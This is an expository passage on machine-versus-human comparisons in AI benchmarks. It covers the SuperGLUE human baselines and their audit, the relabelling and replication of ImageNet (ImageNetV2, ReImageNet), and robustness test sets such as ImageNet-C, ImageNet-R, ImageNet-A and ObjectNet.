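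MultiRC (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension) tests whether a system can combine facts from different parts of a paragraph. In one story, Susan invites five friends to her birthday party. The first can't come because she is sick, but on the day all five show up. The system is asked whether the sick friend recovered and must mark each of five answers as right or wrong, including "Yes, she recovered", "No" and "Yes, she was at Susan's party". In *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) filtered out easier questions by showing crowdworkers each question with just one of the relevant sentences at a time. They discarded a question if most workers could answer it from any single sentence.

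Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks, including MultiRC, from earlier papers. For the other four they hired crowdworkers, who practised on up to 30 examples and could check their answers. Only workers who scored at or above the median in practice went on to the test. Five of them answered each item, and their majority answer was scored. The test used 100 random items per task, except for the Winograd pronoun puzzles, where it used all 146.

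People got every item right on COPA and on the Winograd puzzles. BERT did slightly worse on the puzzles than a program that always gives the more common answer. Wang and colleagues expected the gap between machines and people to be relatively hard to close on the Winograd puzzles and on RTE, the GLUE task of deciding whether one text implies another.

### From 71.5 to 90.3

BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, or 71.5 with extra training on related tasks, while people scored 89.8. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) reports that Facebook's RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, reached 84.6 within three months, and that Google's T5 nearly closed the gap less than three months later with a score of 88.9.

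T5 has 11 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as BERT, and handles every task by reading one text and writing another. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced T5, noted that it nearly matched people on average across SuperGLUE's tasks and beat them by a large margin on the two reading tasks, MultiRC and ReCoRD. The paper suggested that the scoring of those two tasks might favour machines.

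The last point took over a year longer. The system that gained it was Microsoft's DeBERTa, which Pengcheng He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, had first built at a smaller size. Like BERT, it represents each word as a list of numbers and calculates an attention weight for every pair of words, which determines how much one affects the other. BERT adds the numbers for a word's position to those for its content at the start, so the two are mixed from then on. DeBERTa keeps them apart. Leaving out some learned weights, its attention score for words $i$ and $j$ is

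$$A_{ij}=H_i\cdot H_j+H_i\cdot P_{j|i}+P_{i|j}\cdot H_j$$

where $H_i$ is the content of word $i$ and $P_{i|j}$ is its position relative to word $j$. The first term compares the two words, and the others let the distance between them count. "Deep" and "learning", for example, affect each other much more when they are side by side than when they are in different sentences.

DeBERTa also uses each word's absolute position in the sentence, because relative positions are not always enough to predict a missing word. In "a new store opened beside the new mall", both nouns follow "new", but only "store" is the subject. During training, the model adds the absolute positions just before it predicts the missing words.

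These changes helped on their own. When Pengcheng He and colleagues trained small versions of both networks on the same text, DeBERTa beat RoBERTa by 1.4 points on GLUE's inference task MNLI and by about 5 on a set of school reading exams. But they credited the SuperGLUE result to scaling DeBERTa up to 1.5 billion parameters. On 29 December 2020 a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9, 0.1 points above the human baseline. By 6 January 2021 an ensemble of DeBERTa models had reached 90.3. Google's T5 + Meena had also passed the baseline, with 90.2.

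Microsoft announced that the result "marks an important milestone toward general AI", which connected a super-human score to AGI more directly than OpenAI's founding statement or Clark's testimony to Congress had. In the next sentence, Microsoft conceded that DeBERTa was "by no means" at human level in understanding language, because people can do a new task with few or no examples by drawing on what they learned from other tasks. This concession was serious because DeBERTa's developers had to fine-tune it on each task's training set, while GPT-3 had scored 71.8 with only 32 examples per task and no fine-tuning.

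The result came about 20 months after SuperGLUE's release. Sam Bowman of New York University, who had helped make both GLUE and SuperGLUE, credited it to real innovations, such as learning from unlabelled text. He told VentureBeat that there was "no reason to believe" SuperGLUE could detect much further progress, and that no successor was planned for the near term.

### The average, task by task

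The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, noted that machines had outscored people on SuperGLUE's average but not on every task. The table shows the scores in January 2021 alongside BERT's from the benchmark's launch. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average, as SuperGLUE does.

| Task | What the system must decide | Training examples | BERT, with extra training | People | DeBERTa ensemble |
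|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | 9,427 | 79.0 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB | Does a text commit its writer to a statement inside it? | 250 | 87.6 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA | Which cause or effect is more plausible? | 400 | 73.8 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC | Which of the listed answers are right? | 5,100 | 47.1 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | Which name fills the gap in a statement about a news story? | 101,000 | 71.7 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
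| RTE | Does one text imply another? | 2,500 | 79.0 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC | Does a word have the same sense in two contexts? | 6,000 | 69.5 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC (Winograd) | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | 554 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 95.9 |
| Average | | | 71.5 | 89.8 | 90.3 |

DeBERTa led by 0.5 points overall, but people still led on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa's 9.1-point lead on MultiRC added 1.1 points to its average. Without MultiRC, people would have led by 93.1 to 92.3.

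The single DeBERTa network's lead was even more fragile. Before rounding it was about 0.09 points, and one Winograd puzzle is worth

$$\frac{100}{146\times 8}\approx 0.09$$

points on the average. If the network had got one more pronoun wrong, it would have tied with people.

People's score of 66.9 on MultiRC, which looks very low for questions about short paragraphs, is the average of two measures. On F1, which counts each answer option separately, people scored 81.8 and DeBERTa 88.2. On exact match, which gives credit for a question only if every option is judged correctly, people scored 51.9 and DeBERTa 63.7. Because questions have 5.4 options on average, a small difference in accuracy on single options can produce a large difference in exact match. Someone who judges 89% of options correctly, with independent errors, gets $0.89^{5.4}$, or 53%, of the questions completely right. At 92%,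 this rises to 64%. A three-point difference in accuracy on single options could therefore account for most of DeBERTa's 12-point lead on exact match.

Shavrina and Malykh (2021) argued in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* that the plain average was itself the problem. They recalculated the leaderboard with the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score pulls the result down more than it would in a plain average. This put humans back in first place, with 88.7 to DeBERTa's 87.6.

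But the choice of tasks caused that reversal more than the geometric mean did. Shavrina and Malykh averaged ten scores, because they included two diagnostic sets that SuperGLUE leaves out of its average. People were about ten points ahead on one of these, a set of hand-made inference examples carried over from GLUE. The plain average of the same ten scores also puts people first, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks, the geometric mean puts DeBERTa first, by 89.9 to 89.1, because people's low score on MultiRC lowers a geometric mean more than a plain average.

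### The audit

In a 2023 paper on claims of super-human performance, Declerck and colleagues examined how researchers produced each of SuperGLUE's human scores. They concluded that the comparisons were unfair to people in several ways, though some of their points matter more than others.

They called the difference in test items the most glaring problem. By their count, which includes the two diagnostic sets, people answered the full test set on only three of ten tasks. On BoolQ they answered 100 items and the systems 3,245. A random sample doesn't favour either side, but it does make the human score imprecise. On BoolQ its standard error is 3.1 points, on WiC 2.3 and on RTE 1.1. These three alone give the human average a standard error of

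$$\tfrac{1}{8}\sqrt{3.1^2+2.3^2+1.1^2}\approx 0.5$$

points, as large as the DeBERTa ensemble's lead and about five times the single network's.

Small samples also make some of the human leads less certain. People scored 100% on COPA, but on only 100 items, so their true accuracy could be 97%, below DeBERTa's 98.4%. The Winograd puzzles are better evidence of a human lead, since people answered all 146 correctly and DeBERTa missed six.

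MultiRC, the task that decided the average, has a human score from four native English speakers. Declerck and colleagues report that the four answered all 166 test items. These items are probably paragraphs, because SuperGLUE's makers list 1,800 test entries, about 11 per item, and Khashabi and colleagues collected about 11 questions per paragraph. If so, the sample was much larger than 166 suggests. However, SuperGLUE's makers note that the human score comes from only part of the test set on which they scored systems, so MultiRC may not belong among the three tasks with identical items. Khashabi and colleagues write that they averaged the four people's decisions to get the score, while the audit describes a majority vote.

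Crowdworkers earned $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD, $17 on RTE and $23.75 on the tasks that SuperGLUE's makers tested themselves. The rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suggest that poor pay may explain why people did badly on ReCoRD and MultiRC. Low pay is a plausible explanation for ReCoRD, but DeBERTa also outscored the workers on BoolQ, who earned the highest rate.

The human baselines were also scored inconsistently. Most tasks used a majority vote, but on WiC the researchers gave four annotators about 100 items each and averaged their individual scores, which ranged from 79% to 82%. A majority vote would probably have raised the human score on WiC, but people were already ahead of the models on that task.

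Declerck and colleagues also found official answers that are wrong. A BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. In a MultiRC question about what affects the motion of an object, "Mass of the object" counts as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. In another, about how old an art collector was when he died at 81, "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" count as right, but "81" counts as wrong.

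Exact match magnifies the effect of such errors. If 2% of MultiRC's options had the wrong label, a perfect reader would be marked wrong on about 10% of the questions. A system would be too, unless the errors followed a pattern it could learn from the training examples. Declerck and colleagues searched by hand, mainly in tasks with suspiciously low human scores, and didn't estimate how common the errors are, so their examples can't show how much of DeBERTa's lead on MultiRC comes from bad labels.

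In some cases no label is clearly right. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, 25 participants judged six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three of them. For example, most thought that "fall" has different meanings in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but officially the meaning is the same. Six items are far too few to estimate how many of WiC's labels are doubtful. But the five leading systems of 2023 all scored between 77.1 and 77.7 on WiC, no better than DeBERTa two years earlier. This would be consistent with disputable labels keeping everyone's score down.

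### How much the machines had improved

Most of these criticisms concern whether machines had passed people. They matter less for how much machines had improved, because BERT and DeBERTa were scored on the same tasks with the same labels. DeBERTa beat BERT on all eight tasks, by an average of 18.8 points. Without MultiRC, BERT averaged 75.0, DeBERTa 92.3 and people 93.1, so DeBERTa still closed about 96% of the gap between BERT and people. The largest gain, 31.6 points, came on the Winograd puzzles, one of the tasks that SuperGLUE's makers had expected to stay difficult.

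Scores can rise because models get better at using shortcuts, and Declerck and colleagues suspected that this had happened. In CB, they noticed that a statement copied word for word from the text was usually true, unless a phrase such as "I don't think" came before it. They also cited experiments, including the HANS test, in which BERT had relied on superficial cues, though BERT was by then several generations old.

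Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, had already criticised this kind of argument. He accepted that hype was a problem, and cited Microsoft's claim of human parity in translation as a clear example. But he thought researchers often overcorrected by citing the failures of old systems as if they applied to new ones. He took ten papers at random from a 2021 conference track on analysing language models. None examined a model from after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. Anyone surveying the research would therefore compare the latest systems' successes with earlier systems' failures, and might wrongly conclude that the successes weren't real.

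His main example is Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. On the version of their test with one added sentence, the best system of 2017 had an F1 of 50%. A small BERT network later reached 72% and a small XLNet network 77%, both below the human score of 89.2%. Researchers were still citing the 2017 result as evidence about current systems.

Bowman also warned against reading too much into low scores on tests built from a system's own mistakes. Any system that makes errors will score zero on a collection of those errors. A careful person can also score zero if the test includes only items where that person disagrees with the official label.

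By the time of the audit, machines had moved further ahead of the published human scores. People were eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard, and Declerck and colleagues counted six of ten tasks on which the best of the top five systems outscored them. Five of these are official tasks: BoolQ, CB, MultiRC, ReCoRD and RTE. One system, VEGA v2, outscored people on all five. (ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, scored well below these specialised systems.)

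The sixth is doubtful. It is a diagnostic set of sentence pairs that differ only in whether a pronoun is male or female. The audit's human figure of 99.3 matches the share of pairs for which people gave the same answer to both sentences. The SuperGLUE paper warns that a system can score 100 on this measure by always giving the same answer. VEGA v2 probably did this or something close to it, since it scored 100 here but −0.4 on the other diagnostic set, where guessing gives about 0.

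Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that language models were super-human, but added that without fairer tests "we cannot even claim the opposite". That conclusion seems right for a lead of half a point, but it is harder to accept for the gains on the Winograd puzzles and COPA, where people had perfect scores and models went from far behind to within a few points.

Bowman argued that if machines really were approaching human level on the main problems of language processing, society should expect enormous effects and prepare for them, which it couldn't do if researchers understated what systems can do. He observed that people who study catastrophic risks from AI were paying increasing attention to language models. He attributed this particularly to the jump in ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3, not to SuperGLUE, which he had helped create.

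## The ImageNet comparison repeated with better labels, 2019–2026

ImageNet's human score got a more thorough check than SuperGLUE's, which Declerck and colleagues questioned without retesting anyone. Between 2018 and 2020, a team from Berkeley and Google relabelled about 40,000 photographs, trained five people to name what was in them, and compared those people with 72 neural networks. The team also replaced the scoring rule, because matching a single official label, in one guess or five, is a poor measure of whether someone can recognise what a picture shows.

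### One label and five guesses

ImageNet gives each photograph a single official label, which may not name the main thing in it. In one example from Shankar and colleagues, a groom, a suit and a gown are in the foreground, but the label is "picket fence", for the fence behind them.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces this problem to the original labeling task, in which crowdworkers answered yes or no to each proposed label and were told to ignore other objects. Tsipras and colleagues gave new annotators a short list of candidate names for each of 10,000 photographs and found that 2,156 of the photographs showed objects from more than one category. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object that differed from the official label.

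Some of the categories are also badly defined. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that "laptop" and "notebook" are separate categories, as are "sunglass" and "sunglasses". All the validation photographs labeled "canoe" show kayaks. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other categories, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk.

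Allowing five guesses helps when a photo shows several objects, such as a crowded desk, but it also removes the need to make some hard distinctions. ImageNet has exactly five kinds of turtle: mud turtle, box turtle, loggerhead, leatherback and terrapin. A system that can't tell them apart can list all five whenever it recognizes a turtle and always be marked correct.

Multi-label accuracy avoids both problems. The system gets one guess, which counts as correct if it matches any label that reviewers judged correct for that photograph:

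$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[p_i\in L_i\right]$$

Here $p_i$ is the guess for photograph $i$, $L_i$ is the set of its correct labels, and the bracket equals 1 if the guess is in the set and 0 otherwise. For the 72 networks, multi-label accuracy was typically 8.9 points higher than accuracy with one guess at the official label, and 7.4 points lower than accuracy with five guesses.

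### ImageNetV2

Another worry was that networks had become too well adapted to one set of photographs. The labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are public, and researchers had been tuning their networks on them for years, with no limit like the one Baidu broke on the test server. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new set of 10,000 photographs, called ImageNetV2, for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took candidates from the photo site Flickr with roughly the same upload dates as the originals, and asked crowdworkers the original yes-or-no question about each. They then chose photographs so that, in each category, crowdworkers confirmed the new labels about as often as the old ones.

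Every network was less accurate on the new photographs, by 11 to 14 percentage points when allowed one guess. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72% with one guess and from 96% to 90% with five. Recht and colleagues equate the five-guess drop with about five years of progress.

Tuning on the old photographs is unlikely to explain the lower scores on the new set, because the networks ranked in almost the same order on both. Each point gained on the old set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, so the latest networks lost slightly less than the others. They had been tuned the most and should have lost the most if tuning were the cause. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate photographs, so a network's score depended heavily on details of how people picked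 the pictures.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason the new set might be harder despite the careful matching. Only about ten crowdworkers had judged each candidate, so luck affected which ones seemed clear. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidates are doubtful, meaning 60% of all crowdworkers would confirm the label, and the other 100 are clear, meaning 90% would. If only the photographs that exactly nine out of ten crowdworkers confirm are kept, about 4% of the doubtful ones pass (36 photographs), along with 39% of the clear ones (39 photographs). Nearly half the selection is therefore doubtful, although every photograph in it scored 90%. This affects the old photographs less, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most of the doubtful ones.

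Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new crowdworkers. On average, 85.2% confirmed the labels in the old set and 80.7% confirmed those in the new one, whereas the original measurement had put the new set two points ahead. After correcting for this discrepancy, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Photographs with several valid labels seem to account for much of the drop too. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found that such photographs made up about 48% of ImageNetV2 but only 16% of the original set. The 315 networks they tested lost between 6 and 14 points when only the assigned label counted as correct. When any valid label counted, the networks lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than one.

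The gap between 48% and 16% probably overstates the real difference, because the two teams used different labelling procedures and one may have looked harder for extra objects. Anzaku and colleagues themselves cite much closer figures, 34.4% and 30.0%, from the Berkeley and Google team, which labelled both sets in the same way. On that team's labels the networks still lost 5 to 8 points, so images with several valid labels would explain roughly half of the drop.

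### Five people and 2,000 photographs

None of this shows whether people also find the new photographs harder. Shankar and colleagues spent more than a year testing that. In November 2018, three members of the team, called A, B and C, began reviewing all 182,597 distinct answers that the 72 networks had given for 40,683 photographs, about half of them from ImageNet and half collected for ImageNetV2. They then didn't look at the photographs for six months.

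In October 2019, D and E joined the other three for training on 3,000 other photographs. The training addressed the weaknesses that Karpathy's errors had revealed five years earlier. The five learned breeds and species by practising on sets limited to one group, such as terriers or monkeys, with immediate feedback. They could search the list of categories or browse it by meaning, to avoid forgetting any. They had 100 sample images for each category, compared with Karpathy's 13, and a 400-page guide to the finer distinctions. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience checked particularly difficult breeds.

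All five then labelled the same 2,000 photographs over 28 days, 1,000 from each set in random order, with one guess per photograph. The median time was 26 seconds per photograph and 36 hours for the whole task, though one photograph could take up to 40 minutes. Afterwards the team reviewed the human answers too, since a person might have named something in a picture that no network had. They mixed in networks' answers to reduce bias. The table gives multi-label accuracy in per cent:

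| | ImageNet, all categories | ImageNetV2, all categories | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50, a small ResNet | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 92.3 | 86.7 |
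| FixRes, the best network | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |

On the original photographs, three of the five people beat the best network, which had trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and two did worse. A paired test of person E, the best of the five, against that network gives a p-value of 0.037. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because E was chosen for the comparison after the scores were known.

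The result is much clearer on ImageNetV2, where all five people beat the best network. Four of them lost less than a point and the fifth, C, gained half a point, while the networks lost 5 to 8 points. If the new photographs were simply harder to recognise, people should have lost points as well, so something about the networks must be part of the explanation.

People were also clearly better than the networks at the 590 categories of objects rather than living things. The best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network scored 95% on the old set and 89% on the new one. All five people got the same ten photographs wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks got the same 27 photographs wrong, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Karpathy's and GoogLeNet's errors had split in much the same way in 2014.

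The five people tested had also written the study, which is a weakness. They explain that it would have been hard to get anyone else to put in the time. A, B and C had also seen the test photographs and their labels before, and C holds the record scores on objects. But D and E had never seen them, and both beat the best network overall and scored 98.8% on ImageNet's objects, so memory can't explain the main result. The scores don't show how well an ordinary adult would do. The untrained people AI Impacts tested got about 81% right with five guesses.

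### Models pass the best person

Also in 2020, networks overtook a different human standard, ImageNet's own labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the validation set. They took candidate names for each photograph from six networks, and wherever the networks and the official label didn't all agree, five annotators judged every candidate. The official labels, scored as predictions, matched the new ones 90.02% of the time. Two networks did slightly better, with 90.55% and 90.54%. One of them had supplied some of the candidates, which may have favoured it a little, but the official label counted as an extra vote on animals.

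A network can be more accurate than the labels it learned from because scattered mistakes in a million examples partly cancel out. It can also learn patterns in how the labels were assigned. Most photographs labeled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a perfect observer who picked one of the valid names at random would match the official label only 30% of the time. One leading network matched it 71% of the time, presumably because it had learned which sort of desk gets which label in ImageNet. Among the stronger half of the networks they compared, each extra point of accuracy on the official labels came with only about half a point on the new ones.

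Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined the remaining mistakes. Their three-billion-parameter network made 676 apparent errors on Shankar's multi-label set of about 20,000 validation photographs, and a panel of five reviewed each one. In one case the network had classified a yellow car with no taxi sign as a taxi. The reviewers recognised a bridge in the background, looked up what taxis in that city look like, and found that the network was right. They decided that 298 of the 676 apparent errors were correct answers, unclear cases or the result of faulty labels.

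The panel judged about 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who knew the categories. The network called one tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Vasudevan and colleagues collected 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong networks had made such mistakes. A fifth network still got 42 of them right. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), Peychev, Müller and colleagues used a program to sort the errors of 962 networks and found that severe failures make up a smaller share of the errors in more accurate networks.

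Vasudevan and colleagues also compared their network, and a stronger one called Greedy Soups, with person E on the 1,000 ImageNet photographs from the earlier contest, using the corrected labels:

| | All categories | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person E | 97.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Three-billion-parameter network | 97.8 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |

Greedy Soups led by about 12 photographs in 1,000, and almost all of that lead came from photographs of living things. On objects, person E led by about one photograph, which is effectively a tie. The correction may have helped the networks slightly, since the panel checked only photographs that a network had apparently got wrong and didn't look for cases where a network had agreed with a bad label. But reviewers had already given E's answers the same advantage in 2020.

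### ReImageNet and current models

By 2024, several projects had corrected parts of ImageNet, and they often contradicted each other. 57% of the validation photographs had been reviewed by more than one project, but the projects' labels were identical for only 33%. A group in Prague therefore relabelled all 50,000 from scratch. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published the result, ReImageNet, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026). Seven trained annotators rewrote category definitions where necessary and drew a box around each object, with suggestions from AI models to help them notice things.

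Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the official labels are wrong. This figure evidently includes the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Another 8.3% do show something from the list, but the official label isn't among the correct ones. Some errors are plain, such as a suspension bridge labeled "pier". Others took research to identify. The annotators traced a photograph of a supposed Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder. A hand check by Russakovsky and colleagues in 2014 had found an error rate of only 0.3%, probably because they were looking for plain errors, whereas Volkov and colleagues also questioned species and definitions.

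The share of photographs with several valid labels is 33.3%, compared with between 11% and 22% in earlier projects. This number depends on how closely the annotators look. They first tried to label every visible object, but they kept finding things a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only by zooming in, so they switched to labeling what a viewer notices straight away. They are still checking the labels but expect only minor changes.

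ReImageNet has no human score, so it can't show how people compare with the models of 2026. The best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested, EVA-02, scores 91.4% on the new labels. This score can't be compared directly with Greedy Soups' 98.6%, because nobody has reviewed EVA-02's apparent mistakes one by one. EVA-02 gets about 97% right on photographs where the old and new labels agree, but only 36% on those with one valid label where the official label is wrong, which suggests that it learned some of ImageNet's errors. On the official labels it does about as well as Greedy Soups did, so it would probably also beat person E overall and roughly tie on objects, but the human answers in that comparison date from the winter of 2019–20.

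Chat models, which are much more general, do worse on this test. GPT-5.4 scores 77.6% on the new labels, up from 72.5% on the old ones. Part of the gap comes from naming, since a chat model hasn't been trained on a million examples of how ImageNet uses its names. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) warn that a multiple-choice test with four names inflates scores, and that replacing random wrong options with easily confused ones lowers accuracy by 10 to 15 points. They gave the older GPT-4o all 1,000 names to choose from and tested it on 625 of the categories, leaving out most of the difficult wildlife. Better labels raised its score from 76.4% to 82.4%.

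The annotators then rechecked difficult photographs on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half the cases, they adopted its answer or added it to their own. In these disputes, the trained annotators, whose labels were supposed to be the standard, were wrong or incomplete about as often as the model. Testing whether machines beat people at naming photographs now requires labels more accurate than either produces.

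### The 0.16 points of 2015

Microsoft's lead over Karpathy in February 2015, 0.16 percentage points, comes to 160 of the 100,000 test images. If the test labels are wrong as often as ReImageNet found the validation labels to be, about 12,000 of them are wrong. The two error rates should be similar, because ImageNet's makers collected the test and validation images together and split them at random. Allowing five guesses hides many of these errors, because a contestant can name both vipers or both kinds of portable computer. But a lead of 160 images could easily come from being slightly better at predicting faulty labels.

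The choice of person affected the comparison even more. The five people Shankar and colleagues tested had all trained for the same task, yet their scores differed by up to 5.4 points, more than 30 times Microsoft's margin. All five also outscored the networks of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points of multi-label accuracy.

This does not refute Microsoft's result under the five-guess rule. The five people of 2020 had more practice and better materials than Karpathy did, and he might have scored below them. But when people and machines each got one guess and any correct answer counted, machines were still well behind trained people in 2015. The best network first beat the best of the five between 2020 and 2022, five to seven years after the headlines, and even then only because it identified animals more accurately.

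## Robustness tests built on ImageNet, 2018–2026

ImageNetV2 was intended to change as little as possible about the photographs, but networks still lost accuracy on it while trained people did not. Other researchers changed the pictures on purpose to see how networks would cope. A person who can name a tricycle in a clear photograph can usually also name it in a pencil sketch, in fog, or lying on its side on a kitchen floor, and they wanted to know whether networks could too. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) observed that some people called ImageNet classifiers superhuman, but that performance was "decidedly subhuman" when the test pictures differed from the training pictures, which is called a distribution shift. Five well-known tests create such a shift while keeping some or all of ImageNet's categories.

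### What the tests change

ImageNet-C keeps the original photographs and damages them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the 50,000 validation images and wrote programs that spoil them in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. Some programs add the grain of a photograph taken in poor light or the blur of a moving camera, and others cover the scene with snow, frost or fog. Because fog hides more than a change of brightness does, the score for each kind of damage $c$ is the network's error divided by AlexNet's error on the same pictures:

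$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of wrong first guesses at severity $s$. The network's overall score is the average over all 15 kinds, in per cent, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50, a 50-layer version of the network that won in 2015, scores 76.7.

ResNet-50's score looks like a gain in robustness over AlexNet, but ResNet-50 also makes fewer errors on undamaged photographs (23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%). Suppose that fog raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 61%. ResNet-50 then gets a good score of 76 for fog, although its error rose by 37.1 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a second score from these increases and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks recognised objects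 better, but damage to the picture raised their error about as much as it raised AlexNet's.

ImageNet-Sketch replaces the photographs with black-and-white drawings. Wang, Ge and colleagues built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 category names, removed irrelevant results by hand, and kept about 50 drawings per category. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the drawings correctly. It mistook a tricycle for a safety pin and an Afghan hound for a mop, apparently because it matched a curved piece of metal or a patch of shaggy texture rather than the overall shape.

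ImageNet-R covers more styles, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. ImageNet's original annotators were told to reject paintings and drawings, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen few pictures like these. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 30,000 of them for 200 categories, which they chose so that a wrong answer would be an obvious mistake rather than a confusion between similar things, such as two breeds of terrier. ResNet-50 was wrong 7.9% of the time on ordinary photographs of those categories and 63.9% of the time on ImageNet-R.

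*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) used new photographs because people who post pictures online tend to show chairs upright and teapots on tables. Paid crowdworkers photographed household objects in their own homes, using an app that chose the room, the camera angle and one of 50 rotations at random. The app showed an animated box turning into the required position and laid it over the phone's camera image so that the worker could line up the object with it. Workers never saw an example of the object, because an example might have led them to pick a typical one. The final set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On the shared categories, networks that got about 70% right on ImageNet got about 30% right on ObjectNet.

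Clutter accounts for some of ObjectNet's difficulty, because a photograph of a kitchen counter, for example, shows many objects besides the labeled one. Cropping the photographs to the labeled object raised accuracy considerably, but *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimated that accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet, even under optimistic assumptions.

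### Photographs chosen because a network failed

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A from ordinary, undamaged photographs that neural networks misclassified. They downloaded pictures from sites such as Flickr and the nature site iNaturalist, and showed ten crops of each to two versions of ResNet-50. They threw a picture out if either version got any crop right, or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, then hand-picked clear pictures of a single object. For dragonflies they started with 81,413 photographs. The networks failed on 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the final selection has 80. The whole test has 7,500 pictures in 200 categories.

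A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17% on ImageNet-A, whereas ordinary networks get at least 90% on normal photographs of the same categories. The selection procedure nearly guarantees such a low score, as Bowman warned about tests built from a system's own errors. If a person and a network each recognise 90% of a large set of photographs and make unrelated mistakes, they are equally good on the whole set. But on only the photographs that the network got wrong, the network scores zero and the person still scores 90%.

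Networks that were not used to select the photographs also failed. AlexNet scored 1.8%, and the largest version of a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, scored 28.2%. So the photographs exposed weaknesses that many networks shared. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and found that networks often named an object that usually appears in such a scene. They named a hummingbird when the photograph showed only a feeder, or a shovel when it showed snow. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, a network's answer changed between a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

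A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on four fifths of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the remaining fifth. Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images raised the score to 11.4%, and changes to the network's design raised it further.

### Effective robustness

A network that is better on ordinary photographs will usually be better on shifted ones too, so a higher score on ImageNet-R need not mean that a network copes better with change. Taori and colleagues proposed a measure in 2020 that takes this into account. They called it effective robustness:

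$$\rho = a_{\text{shifted}}-\hat a(a_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here $a_{\text{shifted}}$ is a network's accuracy on the shifted test, and $\hat a(a_{\text{ordinary}})$ is the accuracy predicted from its score on ordinary photographs, using a trend fitted to many standard networks.

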